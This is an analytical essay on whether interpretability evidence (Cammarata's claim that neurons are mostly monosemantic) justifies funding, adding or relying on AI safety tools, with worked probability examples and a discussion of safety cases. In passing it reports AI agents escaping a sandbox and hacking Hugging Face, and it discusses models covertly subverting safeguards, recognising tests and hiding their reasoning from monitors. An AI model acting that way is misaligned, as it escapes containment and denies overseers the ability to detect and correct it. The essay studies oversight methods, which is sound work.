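On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that seemed to challenge the pessimistic view of interpretability's record. He argued that researchers had misread evidence as showing that neural networks are hopelessly tangled.

Much of that evidence came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because the concepts rarely occur together. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate these concepts. Cammarata had helped establish this view. In 2020, he co-wrote a paper about InceptionV1, an image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars.

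He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and then comes to detect related ones. For example, one language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", in which the letters "iy" never appear together. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the first neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

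In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do. He seems to count a neuron's positive and negative directions as separate poles. Another 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

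A sample of 500 is large enough if the criterion is sound, since the sampling error on 70% is only about four points either way, but the criterion is the weak point. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

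A clever person or AI tool can find a common theme in almost any collection of examples. Researchers could measure this by mixing examples from several different neurons and checking how often the same tools find one main meaning in the mixture. The 90% figure for real neurons would be impressive if the tools found one in only 5% of the mixtures, but nearly worthless as evidence if they found one in 80%. The V-shape explanation is more convincing than the overall percentages because it makes predictions about new images, such as pool tables and snail shells, that could easily have been wrong.

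Part of the argument has some independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. This makes it more plausible that researchers never needed sparse autoencoders. It doesn't establish that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things.

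Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is sympathetic to the essay but warns that Cammarata may be wrong about his result or about what it means. Nanda's larger doubts are about what it means. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

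If a dangerous behaviour depended on 20 neurons, and researchers had an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, they would understand all 20 only 12% of the time. They might notice a problem without understanding all 20, but they would need to understand many more than 20 to be sure there was no problem.

Other experts were more dismissive. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, although he is one of interpretability's strongest defenders. It also cites Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata are probably counting different things, since someone can identify what most neurons mainly do without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Much of the excitement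 came from people who don't work on interpretability, such as roon, who thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history.

Someone who had become pessimistic because of past failures should first update their confidence in the essay's claim, then their confidence in detailed interpretability. Suppose they thought there was a 25% chance that most neurons in large models have one readable meaning. They also thought detailed interpretability had a 40% chance of making AI much safer if this were true and a 10% chance if it weren't, or 17.5% overall. If an essay like this is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, their confidence in the claim should rise to 50%, and their confidence in detailed interpretability to 25%. If independent researchers then confirmed the result and made the claim 95% likely, their confidence in detailed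 interpretability would rise to 38.5%. This evidence alone could never raise it above 40%, because readable neurons might still not help anyone find a dangerous fault.

A ratio of three is a guess, and it could reasonably be higher or lower. Cammarata was arguing against his own earlier work, which people seldom do lightly. But he also works for an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The essay hasn't been peer reviewed, he calls his audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and the technical paper that should let others check it isn't out yet. Earlier announcements in this field, including those about sparse autoencoders, caused similar excitement that later faded.

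If the essay is right that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought, sparse autoencoders may have failed because they were built to solve a problem that hardly existed. Their failure would be poor evidence that models are impossible to understand, but good evidence that the developers of sparse autoencoders misunderstood neural networks for several years. That is a reason to test the essay's account before relying on it.

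Researchers can test Cammarata's theory on the tasks where earlier tools did badly. He expects that mapping a whole network will be easier than pulling out a vague concept such as deception, because each neuron researchers understand helps explain the ones around it. If so, an auditor with a map of a model's neurons should find planted behaviours in AuditBench that an auditor using ordinary chat misses, including in the conversation-trained models where no tool helped much.

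## How much evidence each decision requires

People have to make decisions about interpretability and scalable oversight before anyone has finished testing them. Funders decide whether to pay for research on a technique. Developers decide whether to add it to existing safeguards, and whether to rely on it when deploying a system. Mistakes are much more harmful in some of these decisions than in others, so evidence that justifies a grant can be far too weak to justify a deployment.

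### Funding a technique, adding it and relying on it

Suppose a tool for detecting sabotage by AI models has a 10% chance of working. Research on it would cost $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the tool works. A company could run it as an extra check for $0.5 million a year, which would prevent $20 million of harm a year if it works. The company could also rely on the tool to release a powerful model that it would otherwise hold back. It would gain $50 million from the release if the tool works, but the expected loss would be $950 million if it doesn't.

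Let p be the probability that the tool works, G the net gain from acting if it does, and L the net loss from acting if it doesn't. Acting is better than not acting when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

| Decision | Net gain if the tool works | Net loss if it doesn't | Probability needed | Expected result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research on it | $98 million | $2 million | 2% | Gain of $8 million |
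| Add it to other safeguards | $19.5 million | $0.5 million | 2.5% | Gain of $1.5 million |
| Rely on it for a release | $50 million | $950 million | 95% | Loss of $850 million |

The same evidence justifies researching the tool and running it as an extra check, but not relying on it. The amounts are invented, and nobody can reliably price the loss of control of an AI system, but the conclusion holds even if the amounts change a lot. Research would still be worth funding at 10% confidence if it cost four times as much. If a mistaken release did a tenth of the damage, the company would still need to be about 66% confident in the tool.

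A funder with a limited budget also has to consider what else the money could buy. A project with a 10% chance of working may be worth its cost, but a different project with the same cost and benefit and a 30% chance of working would be a better choice.

OpenAI already uses one interpretability method as an extra check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company monitors its models with classifiers that read their activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. False alarms can also interrupt work, because teams are expected to pause the affected work if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. An extra check with this much overhead needs better evidence than one with almost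 none.

OpenAI doesn't rely on these classifiers alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's several layers of protection, which are meant to limit the damage if any one of them fails. OpenAI adopted some of these layers after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) to contain a highly capable model.

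### The cost of false assurance

In the example so far, a useless tool wastes only the money spent running it. But the company's staff might trust the tool and cut back on other checks. Suppose this causes $3 million of extra harm a year if the tool doesn't work. The loss from adding a useless tool is then $3.5 million, and the chance of the tool working must be about 15%, rather than 2.5%, to justify adding it. At 10%, the company would do better without the tool unless it kept its other checks as strict as before.

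Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much they have reason to. Each satisfactory use increases people's trust in the system, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. They offer the term as a way of thinking about the problem and don't estimate how common it is. They are writing about AI systems in everyday work, but a safety tool could cause the same problem, because a useless detector that never raises an alarm looks the same as a good one monitoring a safe model.

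Space engineers became overconfident in this way before the Challenger disaster of 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the shuttle's nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth. If launches were independent, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

### When a further test is worth its cost

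A test can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision. Suppose a safety tool has a 10% chance of working, and researchers can test it with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. A positive result would raise the probability that it works to 64%, and a null result would lower it to 2.3%.

The funder learns nothing useful from this test, because 2.3% is still above the 2% needed to fund the research. After a null result, the company would stop using the tool as an extra check, but that would save so little that the test is worth only about $37,500 to the company. If the tool also made staff careless, the test would be worth about $1.4 million, because the company should then add the tool only after a success.

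For the release decision, this test alone would be worth nothing, because a success would raise the probability to only 64%, far below the required 95%. Two independent tests of the same quality could together be worth about $1.1 million, because two successes would raise the probability to 97%. Someone who considers only whether the next test could settle the decision would therefore reject both, even though the pair might be a good investment.

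OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.) According to Help Net Security, the company said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to establish "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Waiting was worthwhile only if a bad result would have led OpenAI to change or cancel the large run.

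### Combining indirect evidence

Most of the evidence for techniques like this is indirect, but several weak sources can together be strong. Suppose three sources support the sabotage detector: a plausible account of how it works, a success in an auditing game, and a good score on a benchmark of planted faults. Each result is three times as likely if the tool works as if it doesn't. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and if the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

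(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. Each source alone would raise the probability from 10% to only 25%, so the three together make a large difference, but 75% is still below the 95% the company needs before relying on the tool.

But the sources may all depend on one assumption, such as that sabotage a model learns by accident looks the same inside the model as sabotage that researchers plant. If that assumption is wrong, the account of how the tool works, the auditing game and the benchmark could all favor a tool that never catches real sabotage. In the extreme case, you could predict the other two results from any one of them, whether or not the tool works, so the three count as one result and the probability rises only to 25%.

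People seldom know how much their sources overlap, and even a moderate suspicion that sources share an assumption should make people much less confident in the combined evidence. Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of working, and each source is favourable 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Three favourable results should raise the probability to 75% if the sources are independent, but only to 25% if they always agree. If those two cases are equally likely, the probability should rise to 36%.

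A team can look for overlap between sources by asking what single discovery would undermine several of them at once. For example, if a team relied on three studies of planted faults and then learned that the detector was responding to traces of the planting, it would have to reconsider all three. The team would learn more from a study of a natural fault than from a fourth study of planted ones.

The calculation also has to include unfavourable evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the tool doesn't work as if it does, would lower the 75% to 25%.

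*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, recommends reporting evidence about a model's capabilities, its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately instead of combining it into one safety score. A single score would make it hard to notice when several of its parts depend on the same assumption.

### Whether interpretability makes different mistakes from behavioural tests

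If interpretability catches some of what behavioural tests miss, as Nanda hopes, even a fairly inaccurate tool could be valuable.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is bad, and that behavioural tests catch 80% of bad models. If the model passes, the chance that it is bad falls to 4.8%. How much further an interpretability tool can lower this depends on the share it catches of the bad models that pass the tests, not its share of all bad models. This calculation and the table below assume that no test or tool flags a good model.

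| Tool | Share of all bad models it catches | Share it catches of those that pass behavioural tests | Chance that a model is bad after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the behavioural tests | 80% | 10% | 4.3% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 50% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Specialises in what the tests miss | 30% | 60% | 2.0% |

Researchers who rank tools by overall detection rate would choose the one that catches the most bad models, even though it is the least useful addition. They should also measure how many bad models each tool catches among those that passed behavioural tests.

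The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence that the mistakes differ, because steering seemed to reveal misbehaviour that the behavioural tests had missed. In AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes found what ordinary chat missed, but their gains and losses nearly cancelled out overall.

Interpretability and behavioural tests probably also make some of the same mistakes. Researchers often train a probe on examples they labelled by reading the model's answers. If they mislabel a subtle lie as honest, the probe learns to ignore that kind of lie too. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger phrase that the test prompts don't include, its behaviour and activations may both look normal. Training can also teach a model to avoid both kinds of detection at once.

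Interpretability plausibly catches some faults that behavioural tests miss, but only a few cases support this. Those cases are enough to justify using the two methods together and funding research that measures how much they overlap. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates to calculate a model's overall risk assumes, without evidence, that the misses are independent. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly want researchers to validate measurements of a model's internals before anyone treats them as measures of safety.

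### Who has to prove their case

When the evidence is incomplete, a decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some people think developers should show that their systems are safe. Others think anyone who proposes a costly safety measure should show that it is needed and works.

OpenAI has recently moved towards putting the burden of proof on developers. *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Their first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To continue, developers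 would then have to rely on monitoring techniques they now use as an extra check, so those techniques would need much better evidence.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, thinks the company should already be much more cautious. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he objects to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

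Developers can't gather all the evidence before deployment, because some of it comes only from use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model that could work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This supports gradual deployment if the early stages can't do much damage, but it doesn't support releasing a system to the public to find out whether it is dangerous.

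People who want proof before adopting costly safety measures also have a reasonable concern, because such measures can fail or do harm. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that policy must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

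Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that waiting for it can prevent people from getting it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so policymakers who act only on existing evidence will neglect dangers that are hard to measure.

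Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, just as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can put in their products. Process regulation governs how developers work, and often requires them to record or disclose information, just as food companies must provide nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but is a reason to introduce process rules, because process rules produce the missing information.

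They propose 15 goals of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they found that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

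Critics might object that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of this, and that any heavier rules would come from people acting on what they had learned. The answer about burden is convincing for large companies but less so for small ones, and even at a large company, safety researchers who write reports have less time for research. The answer about heavier rules is stronger, because it would be odd to oppose collecting evidence on the grounds that people might act on it.

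Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics that industries used to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The danger was real in all of these cases, so they can't show how often such calls are mistaken. Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin have the same limitation. Casper and colleagues also point out that five members of Bommasani's group didn't disclose their industry affiliations in the article. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

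The two groups disagree less than it seems. Bommasani's group asks for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. Under either position, a government could still require developers to report how they test their safety techniques.

Whoever wants to act as if an interpretability or oversight technique works should have to show that it does, and the evidence required should grow with the damage a mistake would do. A government would need good evidence that debate improves safety before requiring every company to use it, because the rule would be expensive and could displace something better. It would need much less evidence to require companies that already use debate to publish their results. A company that cites a clean interpretability result as its reason for releasing a dangerous model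 should have to show how often the method misses faults. Critics can't be expected to prove that the method fails, especially when the company controls access to the model.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI advances faster than evidence about its risks. Acting early may commit them to measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is still a theme of the 2026 edition.

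The dilemma is much easier to resolve when a measure can be reversed. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 million a year and has a 10% chance of preventing $200 million of harm a year, and a one-year study would settle whether it works. The rule's expected benefit is $20 million a year, or $10 million after costs.

| Policy over ten years | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it whatever the study finds | $100 million |
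| Wait for the study and adopt the rule only if it works | $171 million |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if the study finds it doesn't work | $181 million |

Governments should adopt the rule now and run the study at the same time if they could repeal it later, but wait for the study if they could never repeal it. People who disagree about whether to act early may therefore disagree about whether governments would repeal a failed rule, rather than about how likely the rule is to work.

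Waiting is valuable here only because somebody runs the study. If nobody does, or if researchers need the rule to get access to the relevant records, waiting loses $10 million of expected benefit a year. This is the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' argument. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also favors acting early. It calls for mandatory national safety requirements and prefers meaningful action to "policy perfection". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this. Anews reports that the company wants common standards partly so that a developer can pause without losing ground to rivals.

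### How a safety case uses different kinds of evidence

A safety case is one way to combine evidence that doesn't fit into a single score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a model won't cause a catastrophe during a training run, and breaks it into smaller claims. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, which can be a test result, a proof, a record of use or a fact about how the system was built.

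*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: that it cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls are strong enough to prevent one, that it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers could make the first argument without interpretability if the model fails even simple versions of the dangerous tasks. Arguing that a capable model can be trusted would be much harder, because developers would need evidence about what it would do in situations that nobody can safely test.

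Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and described what a full safety case should achieve. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that supported an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. A full case could easily take hundreds of pages.

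A shorter example is OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, partly to complement its safety cases. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether its models could covertly work against their developers. The team will check four claims that together form a small safety argument.

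1. *Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.* Apollo can examine the training data and the records of changes to training. This evidence is about causes, so a model can't fake it by behaving well in a test. But it depends on a theory of which incentives lead to subversion, and that theory could be wrong.
2. *Strong evaluations and red teaming do not provoke subversion.* Here the evidence is a clean test result, which is only as good as the test's chance of exposing a subversive model.
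3. *The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* The evidence is the record of real work at OpenAI. It covers more realistic situations than the tests, but it could miss attempts that nobody noticed.
4. *The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* Researchers could test this by checking how often monitors catch known cases. Interpretability could also help if a model doesn't write its intentions down.

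The claims about evaluations and internal use both depend on the claim about detectability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is subversive, and a 25% chance that a subversive model's reasoning would be undetectable, in which case it would pass every test and show no sign of subversion in the record of use. As with models that recognise tests, even unlimited clean results can't bring the likelihood ratio below 0.25, or the chance that the model is subversive below 5.9%. If examining the training data provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, that chance falls to 3%.

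The structure of the argument makes this dependence visible, which a benchmark score would not. It also shows where an interpretability tool would be most useful. If the tool could reduce the 25% to 5%, the lower limit without the evidence about training would fall from 5.9% to 1.2%. Developers would still have to show that the tool could do this, which might require the labelled examples of deception that researchers have struggled to find.

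### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced them.

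OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training AI models cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would look for flaws in training data, try to break into their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. A good argument that a model is safe to train inside a sandbox could do little to justify releasing it to the public, because the argument may depend heavily on the sandbox.

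Confirmation bias is the main danger with safety cases. The people who write one usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a program, has criticised safety cases on these grounds. A safety case can become more persuasive as its writers add evidence, even if none of them has tried to prove it wrong.

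OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague must look for flaws in each safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same documents, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Outside assessors such as Apollo can help if they get enough access to find what employees missed.

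Another common criticism is that safety cases often don't quantify confidence. Doubts about separate claims accumulate, but a reader who sees five well-supported claims may feel almost as sure of the conclusion that depends on all of them as of each claim. Assigning a probability to each claim doesn't fully solve this, since the writers may have little basis for choosing 90% over 70%. It would still help reviewers find the claim that matters most and check whether the conclusion still holds under a more pessimistic estimate.

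Writers can also leave out a danger. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's list but worries about OpenAI's habit of enumerating risks, and doubts that meeting every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This criticism is hard to answer because no amount of evidence about the listed dangers can show that the list is complete. OpenAI's several layers of protection help somewhat, since a sandbox can contain behaviour that nobody predicted.

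Reviewers can check how much a safety case relies on an unproven technique by removing it from the argument. If the remaining evidence still supports the decision, the technique is an extra check, and a 10% chance that it works may be enough to justify including it. If it doesn't, the developer needs direct evidence of how often the technique works. A developer who can't get that evidence can still require less of the system, as aviation engineers did.
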